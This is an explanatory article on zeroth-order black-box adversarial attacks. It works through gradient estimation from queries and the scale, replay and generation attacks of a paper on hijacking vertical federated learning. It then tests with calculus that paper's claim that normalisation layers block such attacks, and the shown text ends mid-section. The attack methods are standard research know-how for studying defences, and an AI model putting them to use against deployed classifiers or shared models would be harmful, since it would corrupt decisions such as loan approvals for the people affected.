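# Do normalisation layers protect neural networks against zeroth-order black-box attacks?

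## What are zeroth-order attacks and normalisation layers?

A zeroth-order attack fools a neural network without looking inside it. The attacker sends the network many slightly different inputs and uses the differences between its answers to work out which small change will push it towards a mistake. A normalisation layer rescales the numbers entering or passing through a network, using either a mean and a measure of spread or the length of a vector. Engineers add these layers mostly to make training faster and more stable, but some researchers have reported that they weaken zeroth-order attacks. Whether to expect this effect depends on how the attacker gets the information and what the layer computes.

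The attacker tries to make an adversarial example, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines as an input designed to make a model err, although a human would take it for a valid input. Attackers used such inputs against email spam filters before deep learning became popular, and Szegedy and colleagues later found that deep networks have the same weakness. In the usual illustration, an image classifier, GoogLeNet, labels a photograph of a panda correctly, then labels a copy with a faint pattern of noise added as a gibbon, with high confidence. The difference between the two pictures is called the perturbation, and the attacker tries to keep it small. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer, such as "gibbon", while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer.

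### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can therefore compute the gradient, a list of the rates at which some measure of the attack's success changes as each input number changes. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the whole list in a single backward pass. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the measure of success, and repeats.

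In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, as a customer of a commercial image-recognition service can. The gradient still exists, but the attacker cannot compute it directly.

Zeroth-order attacks depend heavily on how much the model's output reveals. Score-based access gives the attacker the model's confidence in each class, say 0.71 for panda and 0.08 for gibbon, while decision-based access gives only the winning label. Scores change slightly whenever the input does, so their differences carry information almost everywhere. A label changes only when the input crosses a boundary between classes, so two nearby queries usually return the same label, giving a difference of zero. Attackers with only label access therefore work close to the boundary. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) describes one such method, a random walk along the boundary, and notes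 that attacking without scores requires extra queries.

Score-based attackers turn the problem into minimisation. Tu and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

f(x) = distance(x, x₀) + λ · loss(x)

where x₀ is the original input, x the altered one, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about success compared with keeping the change small. For a targeted attack their loss takes the logarithm of the highest score among the wrong-for-the-attacker classes, subtracts the logarithm of the target class's score, and stops at zero once the target is in front. The logarithm keeps the ranking of the classes and evens out large swings in the scores. The attacker knows the distance term exactly, so only the loss term costs queries.

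The name "zeroth-order" comes from calculus. A first-order method uses first derivatives, and a zeroth-order method has only the values of f.

### Getting a slope out of two queries

Take one coordinate of the input, number i, and write eᵢ for the vector with a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else. The attacker queries the model a short distance h to either side of x along that coordinate. This h is the probe step. If f is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives both answers in terms of the derivatives of f along the coordinate:

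f(x + heᵢ) = f + h·f′ + (h²/2)·f″ + (h³/6)·f‴ + …

f(x − heᵢ) = f − h·f′ + (h²/2)·f″ − (h³/6)·f‴ + …

Subtract the second line from the first. The value f and the curvature term f″ cancel, and dividing by 2h leaves

gᵢ = ( f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ) ) / 2h = f′ + (h²/6)·f‴ + …

So the estimate equals the true slope plus an error that shrinks with the square of h. A one-sided version uses fewer queries because it subtracts f(x), which the attacker already has. Its error is about (h/2)·f″ because the curvature term doesn't cancel. Halving h cuts the symmetric error to a quarter but the one-sided error only to a half.

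In practice, h can be too small, because real services round their scores and some add noise. As h shrinks, so does the true difference between the two answers, until rounding hides it. A good probe step is small compared with the distance over which f bends, but large enough for the answers to differ visibly.

### The bill for a whole gradient

Estimating the slope along one coordinate takes two queries, so estimating a full gradient over d coordinates takes 2d. For a small tabular model with 20 inputs, that is only 40 queries. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 coordinates, so a single gradient requires 536,406 queries, and the attacker needs a new gradient for each step.

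The way out is to stop measuring coordinates one at a time. Draw q random directions u₁, …, u_q, each a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and compute

ĝ = (1/q) · Σⱼ ( f(x + huⱼ) − f(x − huⱼ) ) / 2h · uⱼ

Each quotient measures the slope of f along one random direction, and the formula sums the directions, each weighted by its slope. This takes 2q queries, whatever the size of the input. The same type of estimator can also be derived from natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues introduced to black-box attacks in 2018. NES samples random points around the current input, scores each one, and moves the centre of the samples towards the points that scored well.

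For small h, the estimate averages out to roughly the true gradient, ∇f. Each quotient is close to ∇f·uⱼ, the gradient's component along uⱼ, and because the entries of uⱼ are independent with variance 1, (∇f·uⱼ)uⱼ averages out to ∇f. For larger h, the average is the gradient of a smoothed function, whose value at x is the mean of f over the cloud of probe points around x. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sets out this standard result. A kink or a small flat patch in f therefore need not stop the attacker, provided the probes reach past it to where the answers differ.

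Although ĝ is right on average, a single estimate can be far from the true gradient when q is small. For a function that is close to linear near x, the expected squared error of ĝ is (d + 1)/q times the squared length of the true gradient. For the image above with q = 50, which takes 100 queries, the error is typically about 73 times as long as the gradient, and the estimate points about 89.2 degrees away from it, where 90 degrees would mean no information.

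Attacks with far fewer directions than that still succeed, because the error in ĝ is almost entirely perpendicular to the true gradient. The dot product of ĝ and the true gradient is the average of the squares (∇f·uⱼ)², which can't be negative, so a short enough step against ĝ never raises f, apart from small errors due to curvature and rounding. Such a step lowers f less than an equally long step against the true gradient would, so the attacker needs many more steps. Tu and colleagues quote the standard convergence rate for convex problems, in which the remaining error after T steps is of order √(d/T). At that rate, an attacker should expect to need about four times as many steps to reach the same error on an input with four times as many dimensions.

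Their own estimator is the one-sided version with directions of length 1 and an adjustable scale b, and it uses q + 1 queries. They also prove a bound on its error. One part of the bound shrinks with the probe step. The other part doesn't, and when q is far below d, it is about four times the squared length of the gradient even with the best possible b. An estimate that was always zero would also satisfy this bound. The bound therefore guarantees very little, which is a useful warning against judging an attack by the accuracy of its gradient estimates.

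Noise in the model's answers makes gradient estimates less reliable. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease*, show that the variance of each component of a random-direction estimate has an upper bound proportional to d/(q·h²), where d is the dimension, q is the number of directions and h is the probe step. The bound therefore falls as more directions are used and rises as the probe step shrinks.

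### An example with two variables

Let the attacker's objective be f(x₁, x₂) = x₁³ + 4x₁x₂ and the current input be (1, 2), where f = 9. The true gradient at this input is 3x₁² + 4x₂ = 11 in the first coordinate and 4x₁ = 4 in the second. The attacker knows neither the formula nor the gradient, so it probes f with a step of h = 0.1.

For the first coordinate, the two queries return f(1.1, 2) = 10.131 and f(0.9, 2) = 7.929. The difference is 2.202, and dividing by 0.2 gives 11.01. For the second, f(1, 2.1) = 9.4 and f(1, 1.9) = 8.6, which gives exactly 4. The four queries therefore give an estimate of (11.01, 4), very close to the true gradient. The one-sided formula would have given 11.31 for the first slope.

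Now suppose the attacker can test only one direction and randomly draws u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The queries at (1.06, 2.08) and (0.94, 1.92) return 10.010 and 8.050, so the slope along u is about 9.80. With directions of length 1, the slope times u must be multiplied by d, here 2, for the estimate to be correct on average. This gives 2 × 9.80 × (0.6, 0.8) = (11.76, 15.68). The second entry is far off, and the estimate points about 33 degrees away from the true gradient.

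Even so, a step against the bad estimate achieves most of the decrease in f with half the queries. Moving a distance of 0.1 against the true gradient lowers f from 9 to 7.87, while moving the same distance against the bad estimate lowers it to 8.05. If the attacker also draws the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), the slope along it is 6.41 and the second estimate is (10.25, −7.69). The average of the two estimates is (11.01, 4.00), which is close to the true gradient. Recovery is slower in practice because real draws overlap instead of being perpendicular, and because a single direction gives far less of the gradient in 268,203 dimensions than in two.

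The example also shows how rounding affects the estimate. Suppose the service reports f to one decimal place. With h = 0.1, the first pair of answers becomes 10.1 and 7.9, and the estimate is 11.0, which is still accurate. With h = 0.001, the true answers are 9.011 and 8.989. Both round to 9.0, so the attacker estimates a slope of zero instead of 11.

### How cheap the attacks have become

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, is the attack that gave the field its name. Chen and colleagues published it in 2017. It used the symmetric coordinate formula, and the implementation that Tu and colleagues tested updated 128 coordinates per step, using 256 queries. Tu and colleagues ran it as a targeted attack against a classifier called Inception-v3, on 50 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ZOO succeeded on 76 per cent of them and needed an average of 2.2 million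 queries to reach its first success on a picture. AutoZOOM succeeded on all 50 and needed an average of about 14,000 queries.

Two changes account for the drop. AutoZOOM starts with a single random direction per step (q = 1) and raises q only after it has found a working adversarial example, to shrink the perturbation. It also searches a much smaller space, by designing a perturbation with about 1 per cent as many numbers as the picture and enlarging it to full size. ZOO also searched the smaller space in this comparison, so the gap between the two mainly reflects the estimator. When Tu and colleagues made AutoZOOM search the full-size space, it did not succeed within 200,000 queries.

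They conclude that an attack that wastes queries can give a false sense of robustness. A model that withstands 100,000 ZOO queries may have no protection at all. When an attack runs out of queries, we can't tell from that alone whether the model is robust, the gradient estimator is poor, or the defence relies on gradient masking, which makes gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples.

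Later gains have come mostly from getting more information from each answer. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Shu and colleagues report that their optimiser R-AdaZO fooled a network on one test image in about 2,900 iterations on average, against 15,500 for the older ZO-AdaMM, both using two random directions per iteration. Qiu and colleagues cut R-AdaZO's count from 2,330 to 856 in their own set-up by reusing answers from earlier steps and improving the value they subtract from each answer. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (Qiu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the curvature of f, and reports 403 iterations, against 1,629 for plain random-direction optimisation.

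Those ratios apply only within each paper because the baselines differ. They also don't show that 2026 attacks beat 2018 ones outright, since AutoZOOM's best configuration already averaged 510 queries on MNIST, though with a different perturbation measure and against a different network.

### What a normalisation layer computes

Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. The list that one part of a network passes to the next is called an embedding. Activations can drift to very different scales during training. Normalisation brings them back to a common scale, and its variants differ in where they get that scale from.

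In the formulas below, aⱼ is the jth of n activations for a given input. The network learns the gain γⱼ and the offset βⱼ during training, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

| Normalisation | Output | Statistics | Does one input's output depend on other inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed input standardisation | (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ | Mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ from the training data, computed once | No |
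| Batch normalisation, training mode | γⱼ(aⱼ − mⱼ) / √(vⱼ + ε) + βⱼ | Mean mⱼ and variance vⱼ of activation j across the current batch | Yes |
| Batch normalisation, inference mode | γⱼ(aⱼ − Mⱼ) / √(Vⱼ + ε) + βⱼ | Running averages Mⱼ and Vⱼ, stored during training | No |
| Layer normalisation | γⱼ(aⱼ − m) / √(v + ε) + βⱼ | Mean m and variance v across this input's own n activations | No |
| RMS normalisation | γⱼaⱼ / √((1/n)Σₖaₖ² + ε) | Root mean square of this input's own activations | No |
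| L2 normalisation | aⱼ / √(Σₖaₖ²) | Length of this input's own activation vector | No |

Fixed input standardisation is the simplest form of normalisation. It shifts and rescales the input before the first layer, using constants that never change after training. For photographs, this usually means subtracting one constant per colour channel and dividing by another.

Batch normalisation has two modes, which are often confused. During training, the network processes inputs in batches, and the layer normalises each activation using its mean and variance across the batch (and, in image networks, across all positions in the image). The result for one input therefore depends on the other inputs in the batch. For example, if four inputs have the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 for some activation, the mean is 4 and the variance is 5, so the 5 becomes 0.45, ignoring γ, β and ε. If the other three inputs all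 had the value 9 instead, the mean would be 8 and the variance 3, and the same 5 would become −1.73.

In inference mode, which deployed models normally use, the layer uses stored averages of the mean and variance instead. If these are 4 and 5, an activation of 5 always becomes 0.45, regardless of other users' queries. The layer then shifts and scales each activation by fixed amounts, like input standardisation.

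Layer, RMS and L2 normalisation compute their statistics from each input alone. For an input with activations 1, 3, 5 and 7, layer normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, giving −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. RMS normalisation skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, 4.58, giving 0.22, 0.65, 1.09 and 1.53. L2 normalisation divides by the length of the vector, 9.17, giving 0.11, 0.33, 0.55 and 0.76. The RMS values are √n times the L2 values, where n is the number of activations (here √4 = 2), so the two methods differ only in that factor, the learned gain and the handling of ε.

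These three steps scale the activations by an amount that depends on the activations themselves. Changing one activation changes the divisor, and so changes all the outputs. The steps also remove the activations' overall scale, so doubling all four leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of ε. Layer normalisation also removes any constant added to every activation.

An attacker submits inputs to the network and receives its scores, so the attacker's f is the whole network, including any normalisation step. Does adding that step stop differences between the scores from revealing which way to change the input?

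## Where does the claim come from, and what did the experiment find?

A "yes" to that question comes from research on vertical federated learning (VFL), in which organisations that hold different information about the same people train one model together. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*, showed that one dishonest organisation could often dictate such a model's predictions. When they normalised what each organisation sent in, their zeroth-order attack did much worse, and they concluded that the attacker could no longer approximate gradients. (Pengyu Qiu, the first author, is a different researcher from the Qiu behind the optimisation papers of 2025 and 2026.)

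Qiu, Li and colleagues first posted the work in December 2022 as *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models with Adversarial Embedding*. They revised and retitled it in February 2024, and *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* published it in May 2026. The 2022 and 2024 versions give different numbers for the normalisation test.

### A bank, a finance company and a shared model

Suppose a bank wants to better predict which loan applications to approve. It knows its customers' savings and loans. A finance company knows the same customers' shares and other securities, but privacy law stops the two from pooling their records.

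In VFL, the two parties first work out which customers they have in common. Each party then trains its own "bottom model", which turns that party's features for a customer into an embedding. In the 2024 experiments, every embedding has 16 numbers, however many features went into it. Both parties send their embeddings to a neutral server, which joins them into one list of 32 numbers and feeds it to a "top model". The top model outputs a probability for each class, here "approve" and "reject". The bank holds the labels, so it computes the training loss, and all three models learn from that loss.

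In this example, the finance company is the attacker. It can't see the labels, the bank's features, the bank's bottom model or the top model. But it controls its own bottom model, so it can send the server any 16 numbers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it might do this to sell a service that gets rejected loans approved.

The attacker can change those 16 numbers by any amount. Someone altering a photograph of a panda has to keep the change small, or people will notice, but here privacy protection hides the embeddings from the other parties. The attacker can therefore replace its real embedding with an invented one, and this freedom matters a good deal for normalisation.

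In the normalisation test, the attacker sees the model's class probabilities, which makes the attack score-based, and knows the labels of 1% of the training samples in the target class. Qiu and colleagues argue that parties need the probabilities to make their own decisions and to work out how to split profits, and that a finance company could learn some labels by asking customers about their loans.

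*Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning* calls server queries and labelled auxiliary images impractical in real VFL, and presents an attack designed to avoid needing them. The labels may be easier to obtain than the rest. *HASSLE* (2025), another study of hijacking in VFL, infers labels with high precision from the gradients a party receives during training, using only one known sample.

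### How one party takes over the prediction

The crudest method Qiu and colleagues tested is the scale attack. The attacker picks a random sample from the target class, multiplies its embedding by a factor such as 10, and sends the result in place of the victim's embedding.

In the replay attack, the attacker looks for samples that the model puts in the target class with high confidence, and stores its own embeddings for them. When a customer the attacker wants to help applies for a loan, the attacker sends a stored embedding instead of the customer's real one.

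The generation attack is the zeroth-order one. It looks for an embedding better than any the attacker already has. The quantity to minimise is the target's shortfall,

ℓ(v) = max over j ≠ t of Fⱼ(v) − Fₜ(v)

where v is the attacker's embedding, Fⱼ(v) is the probability of class j, and t is the target class. It falls below zero once the target class leads. The attack runs as follows:

1. Collect samples that the model confidently puts in the source class, such as "reject".
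2. Start with an embedding of 16 zeros.
3. Pick one of the samples and one of the 16 coordinates at random.
4. Query the model with that coordinate raised by h = 0.01 and then lowered by 0.01, and compute the slope of ℓ, gᵢ, with the symmetric formula.
5. Subtract gᵢ from the coordinate, and go back to step 3.

After 300 iterations (600 queries), the attacker has one embedding to use on every sample in the source class. The attacker prepares it in advance because a real applicant may be able to apply only once in a given period, which leaves no time to tune an attack to that person.

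Estimating the whole gradient over sixteen coordinates would take only 32 queries, and 300 iterations visit each coordinate about 19 times on average. The huge errors that random directions produce on large images therefore don't arise. Flatness is a problem, though, because moving one coordinate by 0.01 may hardly change the probabilities. Qiu and colleagues therefore scale an estimate up to the order of 0.1 if it is too small. They don't give the threshold, but the rescaling doesn't change the sign, so the coordinate still moves in the right direction if the estimate had the right sign.

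Poisoning strengthens all of these attacks. Halfway through the ten training epochs, the attacker starts adding a fixed pattern of random noise, r, to its embeddings for the 1% of target-class samples whose labels it knows. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this is 50 images. The top model may then learn to associate r with the target class and to rely more on the attacker's embedding in general. The generation attack then starts from r instead of zero.

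Sending r on its own rarely changes a prediction, but it helps the other attacks. On CIFAR10, when the attacker held half of each image, poisoning raised the generation attack's success rate from nearly 60% to over 90%, and the replay attack's from 30% to 47%. Without poisoning, the generation attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time on three two-class tasks once the attacker held more than 30% of the features.

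### The normalisation test

Qiu and colleagues normalised each party's embedding, left the poisoning on, and varied the attacker's feature ratio, the share of features it holds, from 10% to 90%. The 2024 version covers six datasets. One of them, BANK, holds records of 6,819 companies with 95 attributes each, and the attacker tries to get bankrupt companies classified as healthy. At a feature ratio of 10%, the attacker holds nine or ten of those attributes. For images, the attacker holds a vertical strip. On MNIST, a ratio of 30% gives it about eight of the 28 pixel columns, some of which are blank margin.

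These are the success rates that the two versions give in words for the generation attack:

| Version | Dataset | Feature ratio | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | BANK | 10% | over 99% | 30% |
| 2024 | MNIST | 30% | 85% | 0% |
| 2022 | BANK | 10% | over 90% | 50% |
| 2022 | CIFAR10 | 10% | over 56% | attack fails |
| 2022 | CIFAR10 | 30% | 92% | 53% |

In both versions, the attacks keep their performance once the attacker holds more than half the features.

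The drops are large, and a fall from 85% to zero would be hard to attribute to chance, but their exact size is less certain. On BANK, at the same feature ratio, the attack's success rate with normalisation was 50% in 2022 and 30% in 2024. The defence had no effect on IMDB, a set of film reviews, in 2022, but in 2024 Qiu and colleagues describe an evident effect on all six datasets. They don't explain the change, though the set-up differed. In 2022 they generated ten embeddings and reported the best, whereas in 2024 they reported the average of ten. They also changed the loss function.

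Qiu and colleagues draw two conclusions from the 2024 results that are hard to reconcile. When reporting the test, they write that normalisation weakens an attacker with few features but that "its impact is limited when the adversary has sufficient features". Two sections later, when discussing how an attacker might get round it, they call it "an efficient way to defend black-box attacks like ZOO", with no condition about features. The data support the first statement, but the second is true only for attackers with few features, so someone who read only that passage would greatly overestimate the protection. Their 2026 journal abstract still describes the capability of the defences they tested as limited.

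In the later passage, they also write that normalisation succeeds because it transforms the perturbed input so that "the adversary cannot approximate the gradients". They suggest that heuristic search or perturbations that transfer from another model might get round this, but leave both to future work.

### Did the gradient estimates fail?

Qiu and colleagues give a version of this explanation before they present any results. They predict that normalisation will weaken the attack because the attack estimates the slope of one coordinate at a time. Their experiment measures only success rates, not the mechanism, and some of those rates are hard to reconcile with the explanation.

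In the 2024 version, Qiu and colleagues also report "a similar drop" for the replay and scale attacks. The replay attacker copies an embedding and the scale attacker multiplies one by 10, so neither estimates a gradient. Poor gradient estimates therefore can't explain why these two attacks weakened, and whatever weakened them may also have weakened the generation attack.

In the scale attack, layer, RMS or L2 normalisation would each cancel the factor of 10, because they all remove an embedding's overall scale, leaving the attacker with the ordinary embedding of a random sample.

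The same property could hurt an attacker who knows every gradient exactly. Without normalisation, the attacker could send numbers of any size. The layer fixes the length of the attacker's embedding, so the attacker can choose only its direction.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the top model adds up evidence for the target class and classifies a sample as the target if the total is above zero. The attacker contributes w·v to the total, where v is the attacker's embedding and w is the list of weights the top model gives to that embedding. For a given length of v, w·v is largest when v points the same way as w, and it then equals the length of w times the length of v.

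Suppose the attacker holds few features, so that w has length 0.5, and the honest party's embedding contributes −3. Without normalisation, the attacker can send an embedding of length 10 and contribute 5. The total is then 2, and the attack succeeds. With L2 normalisation, the embedding has length 1, so the attacker can contribute at most 0.5. The total is then at most −2.5, so no choice of embedding will change the prediction.

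If the attacker instead holds most of the features, the top model relies on it more, so w has length 4 and the honest party contributes only −1.5. The attacker can still contribute 4 under normalisation, which brings the total to 2.5. The attack therefore fails at a low feature ratio and succeeds at a high one, as in the experiment, even though this attacker knows w exactly and estimates nothing.

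A real top model has a hidden layer and would learn different weights with normalisation, so the example only shows that capping the attacker's influence could produce the observed pattern. Still, Qiu and colleagues give a similar reason for choosing the defence, citing earlier work which found that limiting the size of activations helps against "numerical attacks". Their other experiments also suggest that the attacker's influence matters. When they held the attacker's share of the features at 10% and divided the rest among more parties, up to ten in total, so that the attacker no longer faced one dominant party, attacks on undefended models did better.

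The gradient explanation also fits poorly with the results at high feature ratios. The attacker's embedding has 16 numbers whether the attacker holds 10% or 90% of the features, and normalisation does the same arithmetic on them in both cases. If that arithmetic made gradients impossible to approximate, it should do so at 90% as well. Yet the generation attack kept its performance when the attacker held more than 50% of the features.

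This doesn't prove that the estimates were accurate at high ratios. The replay and scale attacks work there too, so an attacker with most of the features may need little guidance from gradients. A weaker form of the explanation is also still possible. At a low feature ratio, the top model's output hardly changes with the attacker's embedding, and normalisation might shrink those changes further, until the differences between answers are lost to rounding error. Rescaling small estimates can't restore a sign that rounding has destroyed. In this experiment, that loss would look the same as a cap on influence.

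The normalisation test also cannot rule out that the attack ran out of queries. It kept the default budget of 300 iterations, which can be too few even against an undefended model. In the 2022 version, Qiu and colleagues tried to make an undefended model classify photographs of cats as automobiles, with the attacker holding 10% of the features and using poisoning. The success rate was 0.4% after 300 iterations and 99.4% after 3,000. For birds it rose from 3% to 99.2%. In the 2024 version, the attack on their default pair, aeroplane to automobile, was still improving up to 500 iterations when the attacker held 30% of the features. They do not report a longer run against the normalised model, so the 0% success rate on MNIST could mean either that the attack was impossible or that it needed more iterations.

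### Which normalisation did they use?

Qiu and colleagues write that they normalise each party's embedding using the method from Mustafa and colleagues' 2019 paper, *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*. But the core of that defence is a training loss, not a normalisation layer. The loss pulls the hidden features of each class towards a learned centre and pushes different classes apart. This is meant to stop a small change to an image from moving its features into another class's region, though stronger attacks later broke the defence. The loss does not specify which mean, spread or length to use to normalise an embedding.

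Later in the paper, Qiu and colleagues call the step "layer normalization", and elsewhere they mention normalising "each sample's embedding". The drop in the scale attack's success fits a method that uses each sample's own statistics. Batch normalisation in inference mode uses stored constants, so an enlarged embedding would still come out enlarged. Layer normalisation is therefore the most likely reading, though L2 normalisation is possible. The two would constrain the attacker differently, because L2 normalisation gives a 16-number embedding a length of 1, while layer normalisation gives it a length of about 4 before any learned gain.

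It is also unclear who normalises the embeddings. If each party normalised its own, a dishonest one could skip the step. If the server does it, it has to compute a mean and a spread from numbers that the paper assumes only the party that produced them can read in plain form. The drop in success rates suggests that the attacker could not avoid normalisation in the experiment, but a real VFL system would need a way to enforce it. The paper gives no link to code for the attacks or the defence, which might have settled both points.

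### The measurements that would decide it

Qiu and colleagues don't report the normalised model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, so we don't know how much accuracy, if any, the model lost in exchange for protection. They did check this for another defence, dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. The generation attack almost failed against dropout on the image datasets, but the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed too. In the 2022 version, it fell from 78.04% to 18.56% on CIFAR10 as they raised the dropout probability from 10% to 90%. They rightly gave dropout no credit, because the attack had failed only because the model could no longer classify images reliably.

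They also don't compare the estimated slopes with the true ones. This would have been easy, because they trained every party's model on a single workstation and could have computed exact gradients by backpropagation. There were only 16 coordinates, so they could have checked each estimate's sign and size, with and without normalisation.

The same access would have allowed a white-box attack on the normalised embedding, with the same starting point and number of steps. If an attacker with exact gradients also fails on MNIST at a feature ratio of 30%, poor gradient estimates can't be the main reason for the 0%. If that attacker succeeds where the zeroth-order one fails, Qiu and colleagues' explanation becomes much more plausible.

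## Can a normalisation layer hide the gradient from someone who can only query?

We can check much of Qiu and colleagues' explanation with calculus, without repeating their experiment. The attacker measures the slope of a function f that includes the normalisation layer, so the layer hides the gradient only if it makes f so flat, or so sharply bent, that the attacker can no longer estimate the slope from the outputs at two nearby inputs.

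### Fixed rescaling hides nothing

Fixed input standardisation turns each input xⱼ into zⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ, where μⱼ and σⱼ are constants. Write g for the rest of the network, so that f(x) = g(z). The chain rule gives

∂f/∂xⱼ = (1/σⱼ) · ∂g/∂zⱼ

and the two queries behave in the same way:

f(x + heⱼ) − f(x − heⱼ) = g(z + (h/σⱼ)eⱼ) − g(z − (h/σⱼ)eⱼ)

A probe of h on the raw input is therefore a probe of h/σⱼ on the normalised one. Batch normalisation in inference mode works the same way, with γⱼ/√(Vⱼ + ε) in place of 1/σⱼ. Engineers can fold its constants into the weights of a neighbouring linear layer. This removes the normalisation step without changing any of the network's outputs, so the step can't be what stops an attacker who sees only those outputs.

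Fixed rescaling can still mislead people who test a model, because it changes the units. Suppose the test allows each pixel to change by 8/255, or 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a standard deviation of 0.229, the same change is 0.137 after normalisation. A tester who mistakenly applies the 8/255 limit to the normalised picture allows a pixel change of only 0.0072. The attack then looks weak only because it was allowed less than a quarter of the intended change.

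Tabular data poses a similar problem for the attacker. If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years and incomes one of 20,000 pounds, a raw probe of 0.01 moves the normalised age by 0.0007 and the normalised income by 0.0000005. The income movement may be too small to change the reported scores, but the attacker can fix this by using a larger probe step for that feature.

### What layer normalisation does to a slope

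Layer normalisation is harder to analyse because its mean and divisor depend on the attacker's input. Let x be the list of d numbers entering the layer, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/σ. We ignore the learned gain and offset and the stabilising constant ε for now.

Changing one input, xⱼ, moves the mean and the standard deviation at these rates:

∂μ/∂xⱼ = 1/d

∂σ/∂xⱼ = x̂ⱼ/d

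The second line comes from differentiating σ² = (1/d)Σₖ(xₖ − μ)². The movement of the mean drops out of that calculation because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. The quotient rule then gives the rate at which output i changes with input j:

∂x̂ᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/σ) · (δᵢⱼ − 1/d − x̂ᵢx̂ⱼ/d)

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. All these rates together form a matrix called the Jacobian:

J = (1/σ) · (I − 11ᵀ/d − x̂x̂ᵀ/d)

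Here I is the identity matrix, **1** is a list of d ones (so **11**ᵀ is a matrix of ones), and x̂x̂ᵀ has x̂ᵢx̂ⱼ in row i and column j. *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026) derives the same matrix to study why gradients fade in deep language models. It also proves that the part in brackets is an orthogonal projection, so it deletes certain directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them untouched.

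Layer normalisation removes two directions from the gradient, one that adds the same amount to all d numbers and one that stretches their deviations from the mean. With the 16-number embeddings in Qiu and colleagues' experiment, 14 directions remain. A gradient pointing in a random direction would keep about 94% of its length, before the division by σ.

The attacker loses no information here. Moving the embedding in either of the two deleted directions doesn't change the model's answers, so the true slope in each direction is zero, and the attacker measures it as zero by querying. An attacker with full access to the model gets the same two zeros from backpropagation.

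Deleting directions from the gradient matters much only for very short lists. With d = 2, layer normalisation turns any pair of unequal numbers into (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so there is no slope to find. L2 and RMS normalisation delete only one direction, that of the vector itself.

Qiu and colleagues expected normalisation to cause trouble because their attack changes one coordinate at a time, and normalisation does spread such a change over all the outputs. If the activations are 1, 3, 5 and 7, with a standard deviation of 2.236, and the last one increases, the Jacobian gives rates of change of 0.089, −0.045, −0.179 and 0.134 for the four outputs. The symmetric difference formula, applied to the outputs with the 7 replaced by 7.1 and then by 6.9, gives the same four rates to three decimal places.

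The rest of the network combines these four movements into one change in the score. Dividing that change by 2h gives the slope of f along the coordinate the attacker moved, which is all the attacker needs to decide which way to move it. The attack still works when one input affects four outputs. Ordinary linear layers also spread a probe this way, and zeroth-order attacks work on networks full of them.

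### Longer vectors have smaller slopes

The factor 1/σ deserves more attention than the two deleted directions. Apart from the effect of ε, layer normalisation ignores the overall scale of x, so the attacker's function is scale-invariant:

f(cx) = f(x) for every c > 0

Differentiating both sides with respect to c, at c = 1, gives x·∇f(x) = 0, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the vector. Differentiating with respect to x instead gives

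∇f(cx) = (1/c) · ∇f(x)

so doubling the vector halves every slope. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) states both results for weights that feed into a normalisation layer, and the same calculus holds for activations. *Observable Propagation* (2023) treats activations directly and finds that the gradient through layer normalisation is roughly inversely proportional to their length.

If the attacker keeps the probe size h fixed while the vector grows, the probe becomes smaller relative to the vector and the two outputs move closer together, so rounding can hide the difference between them. With exact arithmetic, the estimate would improve, because its relative error falls with the square of the vector's length.

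The attacker always knows its own vector, so it can avoid this by making h proportional to the vector's spread. Because of scale invariance, probing cx with a step of ch returns exactly the same answers as probing x with a step of h.

Scale invariance also slows down the search. A step along a perpendicular gradient always lengthens the vector, because by Pythagoras the new squared length is the old squared length plus the square of the step. *AdamP* (2020) describes how weights grow steadily this way in ordinary training, so that each further step turns them less. Doubling the vector's length halves the gradient and also halves the angle by which a step of a given size turns the vector, so at a fixed learning rate each step turns it about a quarter as much.

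The generation attack changes one coordinate at a time, so a single step can shorten or lengthen the vector. If the slopes are accurate, the squared length still grows on average over a random choice of coordinate. Qiu and colleagues scale small estimates up to about 0.1, which counteracts some of the slowdown. Dividing the vector by its spread after every step is simpler, requires no queries and doesn't change the model's outputs.

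### Two starting points

Scale invariance breaks down at zero, because a list of 16 zeros has no spread to divide by. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (2022) therefore excludes zero from its definition of a scale-invariant function. In practice, ε prevents division by zero, but the function is very steep nearby. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) keeps ε in the Jacobian and shows that, before any learned gain, the layer can magnify a small change by at most 1/√ε, which is about 316 for ε = 0.00001.

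This matters because the basic version of the generation attack starts from zero. Qiu and colleagues chose zero because a random start might already belong to some class, while zero has no effect on the final calculation. The figures below show how far their probe of h = 0.01 moves the normalised coordinate from zero and from other starting points. They are calculated, not measured in their experiment, and assume layer normalisation with 16 numbers, ε = 0.00001 and no learned gain. In every row but the first, the coordinate starts one standard deviation above the mean.

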